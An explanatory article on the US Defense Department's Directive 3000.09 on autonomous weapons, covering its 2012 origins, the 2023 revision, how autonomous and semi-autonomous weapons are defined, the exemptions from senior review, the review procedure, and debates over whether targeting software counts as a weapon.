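# DoD Directive 3000.09: senior review, human judgment and command authorization for autonomous weapons

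## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, from 2012 to the 2023 revision

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's (DoD, or the Pentagon) policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

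### What a directive is and whom it instructs

The Pentagon sets its internal policy through documents called issuances. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets the current rules for them. The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. A directive establishes policy, delegates authority and assigns responsibilities, and only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may sign one, except for some charters. Instructions and manuals, which lower-ranking officials can sign, contain most of the procedural detail.

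Defense Department issuances, such as Directive 3000.09, instruct the department's own components: the Secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. To direct the public or another agency, the department has to use the Code of Federal Regulations. The directive therefore reaches a weapons manufacturer only indirectly, through the program office that buys its product. It does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

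The Pentagon is supposed to update or cancel a directive within ten years of publishing it. Its rules now also limit most directives to 12 pages and bar them from including procedures. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is 24 pages long and includes a review procedure, so the Pentagon would have to cut the next version, move some of it into a companion instruction, or make an exception.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

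The categories depend on who selects the target. How sophisticated the weapon is does not matter.

- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile is the ordinary example. The pilot picks an enemy aircraft and launches, and the missile homes in without further help. Such a weapon may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot.
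- An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article from July 2026, calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.
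- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended ships since 1980, belongs here. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track.

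The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the popular terms human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) and "out of the loop" (autonomous). The directive does not use those terms.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hard to draw because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets as well as a single one. The 2012 text did not define such a group. The 2023 text limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. An order to attack the column now crossing a certain bridge would leave the weapon semi-autonomous, but an order to attack any tank of that model in the valley would not. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, Paul Scharre (2023) considers this definition the most significant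 clarification in the revision. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Some cases are still unclear. In a Just Security example, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether drones that hunt the tanks one by one would still be engaging the group the commander selected.

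Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on its intended use as well as its capability. Anduril, a US defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, though a change of software or orders could make it autonomous with no change to the airframe. The 2023 revision partly addresses this problem by treating a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs senior review.

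### Formal development and fielding

The senior review applies at two points, formal development and fielding. For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move a weapon from technology work into full engineering. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the phase in which engineers mature the technology and reduce its risks. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use or using it operationally, however the department acquired it. A prototype therefore counts as fielded if troops take it into combat, but not if it is only on a test range.

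Formal development requires approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman must approve again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment instead of the research under secretary.

Laboratory research, early prototypes and experiments come before the first senior review. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that nothing in the directive regulates such work. His reading deserves weight because he headed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. It is right about the senior review but too broad for the document as a whole. The scope clause lists design, development and testing alongside acquisition and use, and the directive does not say when the duty to design for human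 judgment begins.

### Why the Pentagon wrote the directive

The best first-hand evidence of why the Pentagon made a rule on autonomous weapons is the purpose clause of the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive was meant to assign responsibilities and set guidelines to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures in these weapons that "could lead to unintended engagements". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, and it includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The glossary lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and infiltration of the supply chain.

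Carter's text mentions no particular accident. There had been some, though: US Patriot air-defense launchers fired in error in 2003.

The 2012 directive repeatedly paired unintended engagements with another danger, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". It addressed both mostly through engineering and training. The department had to test weapons realistically against an adapting enemy, protect them against tampering, and give operators clear ways to switch functions on and off. A weapon that could not finish an engagement in the time its commander intended had to end it or request human input.

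Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the directive as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive appeared two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report on such weapons. Because a Pentagon working group had drafted the directive, the report can hardly have prompted it.

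### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon amended the directive once before the 2023 revision, in May 2017, and the amended copy describes those changes as administrative. The full revision came when the directive reached its ten-year limit. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release. In his 2025 article, he added other reasons. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive banned them. The war in Ukraine had shown how jamming can cut off remotely piloted systems, and the department had since adopted AI principles and set up a new AI office.

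| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Signatories before fielding | The same three | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman |
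| Exemptions from senior review | Three: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised local defense of crewed sites and platforms; non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Four: the same three, with local defense widened to networked weapons, plus supervised defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Changed versions of approved weapons | No test for when a new approval is necessary | New approval if changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures go beyond the earlier one |
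| Help with the process | None | A working group and a one-page flow chart |
| AI ethical principles | None | Five, adopted by the department in 2020 |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Waiver in urgent cases | Request by all three signatories; no waiver of the legal review | Request by any one of four officials; no exception for the legal review |
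| Person at the controls | "Human operator" | "Operator" |

The new signatories partly reflect a 2018 reorganization in which Congress and the department split the old acquisition office in two. But replacing the Chairman with the Vice Chairman did slightly lower the rank of that signatory.

The working group addresses a practical complaint about the 2012 directive, which, Scharre explains, described a review without saying how to start it or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one. Requests now go to the Under Secretary for Policy. The working group, which includes lawyers, testers, acquisition staff and Joint Staff officers, advises programs on whether they need a review and supports the officials who conduct it, but it has no vote. The flow chart presents the exemptions as a series of yes-or-no questions. The 2023 text also requires the acquisition side of the department to document every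 finding that a weapon is exempt, which Scharre describes as a new box to check.

The **AI ethical principles** require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the most concrete requirement for a weapon, because it means people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. The principles applied to the department's AI before 2023, but it had been unclear how they related to the autonomy directive.

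Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot now field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. That is true, but the limits are whatever the commander and operator intend. The directive sets no maximum, so a commander could intend a very large area or a very long patrol.

Other revisions loosened the language. The 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, but since 2023 testing has had to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. A new sentence in the glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission. An official told civil society groups that the change from "shall" to "will", which looks like another weakening, came from the department's style guide, which does forbid "shall".

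The 2023 revision also dropped a rule on lost communications, a change that has drawn less comment. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost contact with their operators, they would not attack targets that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. Much of that protection survives through the definitions, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact counts as autonomous and would need review unless an exemption applied. But the directive no longer includes the express design rule or its reference to the operator's authorization.

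The 2023 revision also changed the waiver of the senior review, which the Deputy Secretary may grant in cases of urgent military need. The waiver paragraph no longer excludes the legal review that forms part of the senior review. However, a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not mention, still requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they acquire or modify.

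### The dispute over "human", "control" and "unintended"

The revision removed the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon, leaving only "operator". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a journal article, argues that this alters the definition, given where autonomous technology is heading. Scharre in effect disagrees, since the glossary defines an operator as "a person". Scharre's view is more convincing because the 2012 glossary already defined an operator as a person, which made "human operator" redundant. The revision also kept the phrase "human judgment" in place.

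In a second review published in 2023, Human Rights Watch objected that the revision had removed the word "control" from several passages. The old directive referred to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. The revision dropped that phrase in some places and in others referred to such parties "interfering with the operation of the system". An unnamed defense official said that the drafters wanted technical accuracy and that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The United States has also objected to the word in international talks on these weapons. The change probably weakens the directive little in practice, since taking over a weapon is surely a way of interfering with its operation.

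Human Rights Watch also objects to the revised definition of unintended engagements. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. The group fears that the new wording leaves out indirect harm, such as when civilians suffer because a strike damaged civilian infrastructure. The official said the change was meant to broaden the term. Both definitions also include unacceptable collateral damage, so the gap is narrower than the group suggests, but it is still unclear whether they cover harm that reaches civilians later and at a distance.

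### Clarification, green light or missed chance

The Pentagon's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), quotes an unnamed official calling the 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz used almost the same words to reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Kahn (2023), writing from outside the department in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found that the update clarified the policy without substantially changing it.

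Other observers thought the revision would make autonomous weapons easier to develop or use. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association argued that the additional rules might look daunting but would encourage commanders and project managers, who could now see which criteria they had to meet. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles would make autonomous weapons much easier to use in general.

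This reading fits the text well, since almost every addition either explains how a program can obtain approval or exempts more weapons from needing it. The main exceptions are the limit on geographic area, the rule on changed versions, the AI principles and some further testing duties. The experts gave no figures for how many programs moved forward because of the new clarity.

Human Rights Watch considered the revision a missed opportunity. The revised directive kept the waiver, left "appropriate" levels of human judgment undefined, and still permitted weapons that target people if they were approved. Officials also would not tell civil society groups whether any particular weapon had gone through review. Human Rights Watch welcomed the geographic limit, but it wanted outright bans on weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" and on autonomous weapons that target people. The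 Pentagon had not set out to write such bans, and Horowitz rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because he thinks it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

### Two common errors about the directive

**The directive does not ban autonomous weapons.** In 2013, *US killer robot policy*, a critique from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was already complaining that some readers mistook the new directive for a ten-year moratorium. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and the Congressional Research Service, which has no stake in the policy, reads it the same way. Even an autonomous weapon designed to attack people can go forward if it passes review. Just Security makes a subtler mistake in saying that a natural reading of the directive shows the US military does not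 currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The directive sets out how officials may approve such a weapon but does not record which weapons they have approved.

**Nor does it require a "human in the loop".** The phrase is absent from the text, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. His illustration is a future air-to-air missile fired where communications are jammed. A commander has authorized the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then finds its own target by computer vision. Nobody can call it back. In his view the human judgment came before the launch, and the directive asks for nothing more. (Nuclear weapons are a separate case: the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to a president's decisions on their use.)

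Senior officials have helped to sustain the mistaken belief that the directive requires a human in the loop by speaking as if this were policy. The directive's structure may also contribute, because a program that leaves every choice of target to an operator is semi-autonomous and avoids the senior review. This gives program managers a practical reason to keep a person in the loop, even though the directive does not require one.

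In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, to review and update the directive within 90 days.

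## Which weapons need senior review and which are exempt

Paragraph 1.1 of the January 2023 directive sets out which weapons it covers, and paragraphs 1.2.c and 1.2.d divide those into weapons that need senior review and weapons that are exempt. An exempt weapon still has to allow appropriate levels of human judgment, go through the directive's testing and pass a legal review. The directive imposes none of these requirements on weapons it doesn't cover, though other rules may impose similar ones.

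### What lies outside the directive

The directive starts broadly. It applies to lethal and non-lethal force, and to both kinetic force (a bullet or a blast) and non-kinetic force (jamming, for example). It then leaves out:

- cyberspace capabilities, however autonomous
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that carries no weapons
- unguided munitions, such as ordinary shells
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire
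- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions change little, because an unguided shell doesn't select targets and a person steers a wire-guided missile to its target. Cyber capabilities and mines are harder cases because either could arguably fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. Malicious code can find and attack computers without an operator, and a mine explodes when something sets it off, perhaps long after the soldiers who laid it have left. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes an official who believed that the 2012 directive had also excluded cyber systems, and who pointed to other policies that apply to them. The directive gives no reason for excluding mines.

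The exclusion for unarmed platforms ends once a platform is armed. Human Rights Watch recalls criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because they entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. Under the 2023 text, a surveillance drone fitted with a missile becomes a weapon system and needs senior review if it can choose its own targets and no exemption applies.

### The four exemptions

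Four kinds of weapon fall under the directive but do not need senior review.

| Exempt weapon | Who selects the target | Permitted targets | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | An operator | People or objects | No mode in which the weapon is meant to work autonomously |
| Defense of installations with personnel and of crewed platforms | The weapon, under an operator's supervision | Materiel | Local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks |
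| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | The weapon, under an operator's supervision | Materiel | The vehicle or vessel is on an operational deployment |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons | The weapon, with or without supervision | Materiel | Compliance with the Pentagon's directive on non-lethal weapons |

"Materiel" is the military's word for equipment. The 2012 text instead allowed supervised defensive weapons to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and Scharre considers the two phrases equivalent. His examples of materiel targets include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside, so a weapon that shoots down a crewed bomber can qualify even if it kills the crew.

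The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the widest, since it covers most of today's precision-guided weapons. It allows lethal force against people, in attack or defense, because an operator has chosen the target.

The exemption for defending installations and crewed platforms covers attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation", but incoming missiles are the obvious case. Horowitz explains that such defenses have existed for decades and that the ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe. Even Human Rights Watch accepts that such an exception may be legitimate, although it mistakenly describes the exempt systems as semi-autonomous when they are autonomous weapons supervised by an operator.

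Before 2023, these defensive weapons had to be at the installation or on the platform they protected. Scharre points out that this put people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The current text also allows "networked defense", in which a launcher can protect a base some distance away. The operator must still be able to stop an engagement, but will now often depend on a communications link that an enemy can jam.

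The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser still. It does not require the defense to be local, or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Scharre, who noticed the omission, points out that the department could now put a supervised version of Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air-defense system, on an uncrewed vessel without the special approval that the 2012 directive would have required. Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change also made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a four-legged robot, provided that it targets equipment. Oddly, the directive now restricts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles less than weapons that defend crewed ships. It also does not define "defending", so the exemption could arguably cover an armed drone that escorts other drones into enemy territory and fires on air-defense launchers along the way.

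In 2012, the Department of Defense gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of exempt non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons. A jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars by itself needs no senior review or supervising operator. A launcher that catches drones in nets would not qualify for this exemption because a net applies physical force, so its developers would have to rely on one of the exemptions for supervised defense.

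Officers have misread these rules in ways that could hold back weapons the policy allows. Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described one case in a 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, had said in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point. Allen called this "simply wrong" and noted that the policy expressly exempted the kind of defense Pelini's office was developing. But the exemption covers only supervised weapons, so a counter-drone gun that no operator could stop would still have needed senior review.

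### Four weapons put through the test

The directive's flow chart first rules out senior review for weapons covered by an earlier approval and weapons meant only for semi-autonomous use. Three questions then cover the other exemptions, and a weapon that qualifies for none of them goes to senior review.

The Phalanx, a ship's close-in defense gun, has an automatic mode, so it does not count as purely semi-autonomous. It is exempt from senior review because a sailor supervises it, it fires at missiles and aircraft, and it protects the crewed ship that carries it from attacks too fast or numerous for manual control. The exemption requires supervision and a weapon that aims only at materiel, as well as a defensive purpose, so Horowitz's shorter reason, that the gun is "purely defensive", is incomplete.

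Suppose a pilot identifies a particular group of enemy tanks and launches a missile that locks on to one of them after launch. The missile is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review, even though nobody supervises it in flight and the tanks have crews. The pilot does not have to choose the exact tank, because the formation counts as a specific target group.

The missile may be unable to tell the chosen formation from other tanks. The directive accepts such weapons if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. For example, the pilot might launch only when no other vehicles are near the formation. If a civilian truck then drives into view and the missile hits it, that would be an unintended engagement, but it would not make the weapon autonomous.

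A loitering munition that attacks any tank of one model needs senior review. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives into it. The operator chooses a type of target by loading the tank model's signature, but the directive states that a type is not a specific target group, so the drone is selecting its own targets and is autonomous. It meets none of the exemptions because it is used to attack rather than defend, and it uses explosive force. A button that let an operator call off the attack would make the drone operator-supervised, but it would still need review.

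**A sentry gun that can fire on people** needs senior review if it picks out intruders and shoots them without an operator selecting them. Guarding a base under human supervision does not exempt it, because that exemption covers only materiel targets. If a guard has to select each person before the gun fires, and the gun has no autonomous mode, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. A gun that can operate either way needs review for its autonomous mode.

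The case is less clear if the sentry gun can shoot down drones automatically under supervision but can fire on a person only after a guard selects that person. Each use fits an exemption on its own, and paragraph 1.2.c exempts systems whose intended use falls within the listed policies, so the gun probably does not need review. But the flow chart has no question about weapons that combine exemptions, so the gun's program office would be wise to consult the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons.

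Whether a weapon needs senior review does not depend on whether it uses AI. Allen's CSIS commentary gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which can loiter for up to nine hours, compare radar signals with a stored library and attack a match. Traditional software is enough for this. A hypersonic missile that used AI only to adjust its flight path would be no more autonomous under the directive, because the AI would not be selecting targets.

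### When a weapon can do more than its users intend

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its capability, as one that "can select and engage targets", but defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its purpose, as one that "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose users always choose for it, therefore meets both definitions.

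Paragraphs 1.2.c and 1.2.d resolve the overlap mostly in favor of purpose. They exempt semi-autonomous weapons with no modes "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Scharre summarizes this as a rule that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review, and names Aegis and the Army's Patriot as weapons with such modes. His summary is too strong because Aegis and Patriot can still qualify under the exemptions for supervised defense, and because the text refers to modes that the department intends to use autonomously. It does not clearly cover an ability that exists in the software but appears in no approved plan or manual.

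Just Security treats this as a central weakness of the definitions, because some weapons that could operate autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its main example is Anduril's Altius drone, whose operators still approve each attack. It also describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that could keep pursuing a selected target after losing its data link, although operators flew it themselves until the final dive. The Altius is the stronger example, because only the approval step separates it from an autonomous weapon. The Switchblade would be semi-autonomous even without a link, since an operator chose the target it pursues.

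The problem also makes it hard for outsiders to classify a weapon. A 2021 United Nations report discussed the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya that engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. Examining the drone would not settle the question, because under the Pentagon's definitions the answer depends on whether someone had selected those targets beforehand.

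Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can use similar technology. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a radar-guided missile attack as semi-autonomous. A pilot believes there is an enemy radar at a certain place and launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. The Harpy also homes in on radar signals, but its operator sends it to wait for any radar that matches its library, whereas the pilot had a particular radar in mind.

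Mark Gubrud (2015) objected to this distinction in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He pointed out that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection, and that an operator can select the target before the weapon starts searching. Commanders could therefore send a semi-autonomous weapon "on a hunting mission". The 2023 definition of a specific target group partly addresses this objection by requiring the group to be discrete. However, it does not limit how long ago or how far away the operator saw the group, which is why the scattered tank formation described by Just Security is difficult to classify. The Just Security article also warns that if the drones then broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

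To prevent unapproved changes in how a weapon is used, the directive relies mainly on combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in each region or field. They must ensure that no one, without specific approval, uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A commander who wanted the Altius to attack without an operator's consent would need senior review first, unless the new use met another exemption. The directive also requires exemptions to be documented twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

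These safeguards depend on people following and recording the rules, since the directive does not expressly require a technical lock to stop an operator from switching on an unapproved capability. Human Rights Watch says it is unclear who is responsible for determining whether a weapon needs review. The 2023 text assigns part of this work to the military services, which must submit weapons that need approval and can ask the working group for advice. But this means the organization that wants the weapon initially decides how to classify it.

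A test based only on capability could require three of the Pentagon's top officials to review ordinary guided weapons, because many homing missiles can strike a vehicle that nobody selected. New software can also add an autonomous capability years after the first review. It would be more practical to keep intended use as the test and require proof, through testing or a software lock, that a weapon cannot do what its users say they do not intend it to do.

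### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The directive applies to weapon systems, but software outside the weapon increasingly helps determine what the weapon attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

The existing definition of an autonomous weapon system depends on whether a system can select and engage targets and does not mention what the system is made of. Bondar and Mande think people still apply it mainly to the "effector", the drone or munition that strikes. But software that commands many drones can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to attack. They conclude that such software selects and engages targets in the directive's sense and will soon do so without an operator. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as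 any "agent" with this ability, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

Ukraine's Delta software is an example of what they have in mind. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now uses data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots, and it helps coordinate a force that uses around 400 types of drone. The closest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon built for intelligence and targeting and made a formal program in March 2026.

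Neither example yet amounts to autonomous selection. Bondar and Mande report that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. They expect the coordinating software to make such decisions "eventually". For now, the systems they describe mostly provide decision support, in which software gathers information or suggests targets and a person chooses.

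The current text may already cover the fully automated version. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's military dictionary. NIST's *Weapons System* reproduces that definition as one or more weapons together with "all related equipment, materials, services, personnel" and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency. If a program chose a tank and sent a drone to destroy it without a person selecting the target, the program and the drone together could well count as an autonomous weapon system.

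Bondar and Mande's case is stronger for shared software. A network such as Maven can serve many weapons that different offices buy. Each drone's program office might have classified it as semi-autonomous, expecting a person to supply the target. If the network later began supplying targets automatically, every connected drone would in effect become part of an autonomous weapon, although nobody had changed the drones. Commanders would need approval for this new use, but the directive does not specify which office should submit the combined system for review. An explicit reference to software in the directive would at least make the software's owner responsible.

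The proposed definition would not cover decision support because, like the current definition, it applies only when a system acts without further intervention by a human operator. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader and could include a program that only recommends targets. Such a program still would not necessarily need senior review. Under the directive's glossary, semi-autonomous weapons can identify potential targets and bring them to an operator's attention, so the program could be exempt for the same reason as a homing missile. Counting it as a weapon would mainly bring it under the directive's rules on testing, training and clear displays for operators.

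Those rules could still be useful. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS article, relays reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. That averages about one attack every minute and a half, though many people may have worked on them at once. Early in the war, US forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labeled a military facility. The article does not establish that Claude selected the school, but the episode shows how a person can formally choose a target while relying on information they have little chance to check.

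NOTUS also says the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways to test it. This is accurate for AI tools outside weapon systems but too broad for weapons, because the directive requires developers to test any AI in them and follow the department's AI principles.

Just Security raises a related uncertainty about "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for software that can plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. The same agent could summarize intelligence in the morning and send a drone to attack in the afternoon. Its classification would have to depend on the task, and the directive gives little guidance on systems that switch between tasks.

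### The case for keeping the present definitions

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update and requires annual reviews to keep pace with AI. Bondar and Mande think the update will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon system, but the memorandum's instruction on the directive does not prescribe one. Other specialists favor smaller changes.

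The best argument for the present definition is that it does not depend on a particular technology. It applies equally to a radar-hunting drone from the 1990s and to one that recognizes tanks by computer vision. Allen's 2022 CSIS commentary similarly found no need for a broad rewrite, and reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Commission on AI, a body set up by Congress, agreed. Allen wanted clearer rules on which weapons need review and on how the process handles retrained AI models. The 2023 revision supplied the flow chart and a test for modified weapons. Allen had also suggested defining "AI-enabled". The revision did not do so, but whether a weapon needs senior review does not depend on that term.

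Horowitz told NOTUS that his office had drafted the directive to adapt to new technology. He has an interest in defending that work, but the range of weapons the definition covers supports his claim. Just Security is more critical of the text but also favors updating the definitions over overhauling them. It calls on the Pentagon to explain how they apply to current weapons, how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, and where new uses of AI fit.

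A much wider definition would also create problems. If every program that could contribute to an attack counted as a weapon, the Pentagon would have to apply weapons rules to software for mapping, intelligence and perhaps logistics. Officials would then need new exemptions to keep the senior review manageable, and they would argue over those exemptions in place of the current arguments. A separate rule for decision support could address hurried or poorly informed human choices more directly.

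The Pentagon could settle many of the remaining cases without changing the definitions. The directive already makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy responsible for issuing guidance on applying it. That guidance could state that software counts as part of a weapon system when it selects the target, and explain what operators must do when a target group they selected breaks up before the weapon arrives.

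## How the senior review works, from request to fielding

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that searches for and attacks mobile air-defense launchers. An operator draws a search area on a map, sets a time limit and launches the munition. It flies over the area while its software compares camera images with three types of enemy launcher, and it dives when it finds a match. The Army wants to use it where jamming cuts radio links, so the operator may not be able to call it back.

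The Army munition is hypothetical, but similar weapons exist. Russia deployed one called the V2U in February 2025, and Just Security cites reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. The Army's munition would also select its own targets and attack them with explosives, so no exemption applies and it needs senior review. A real case would be a better guide, but Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

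### The request and the working group

The Army can build and test prototypes first, but it must submit the munition for review before the decision to enter formal development. Under paragraph 4.1 of the January 2023 directive, the request goes to the Under Secretary for Policy, to the attention of the Director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

That office no longer exists under that name. The Pentagon created it in late 2021 and merged it with another office in 2023, the same year the directive named it as the place to send requests. DefenseScoop's *In major reorg, Pentagon forms new Force Development and Emerging Capabilities Office* reported that Michael Horowitz, who had run the old office, would lead the merged one. An October 2025 memo reorganized the officials below the under secretary for policy, according to Inside Defense's *DOD chart mapping policy shop reorganization*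 (2025). By September 2026, the Department of War's *Meet the Team* page listed a Strategy and Force Development office but none for emerging capabilities. The mission statement on the department's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Strategy and Force Development* page covers long-term trends and planning scenarios but does not mention autonomous weapons or their review.

An Army program manager who followed the published instructions would be writing to a director whose office no longer exists. Someone in the policy office may well handle the request anyway, since the under secretary is responsible for receiving requests and that post is filled. Elbridge Colby was approving department policies there in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Colby approves Pentagon policy for 'cyber operations-peculiar' monetary awards*).

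Before making a formal request, the Army can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether the munition needs review and what problems the senior officials are likely to raise. Once the review starts, the group supports those officials. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the group would gather the information the officials needed and "put the paper package together".

Ten offices have seats in the group:

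- the three under secretaries' offices for policy, research and engineering, and acquisition and sustainment
- the department's General Counsel
- the chief AI office
- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions
- three Joint Staff directorates, covering strategy, communications and force structure
- the Chairman's legal counsel

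The military services are not members of the group, although they sponsor many of the weapons. Contractors cannot be members either. The under secretary of defense for policy chooses the chair and approves the group's charter.

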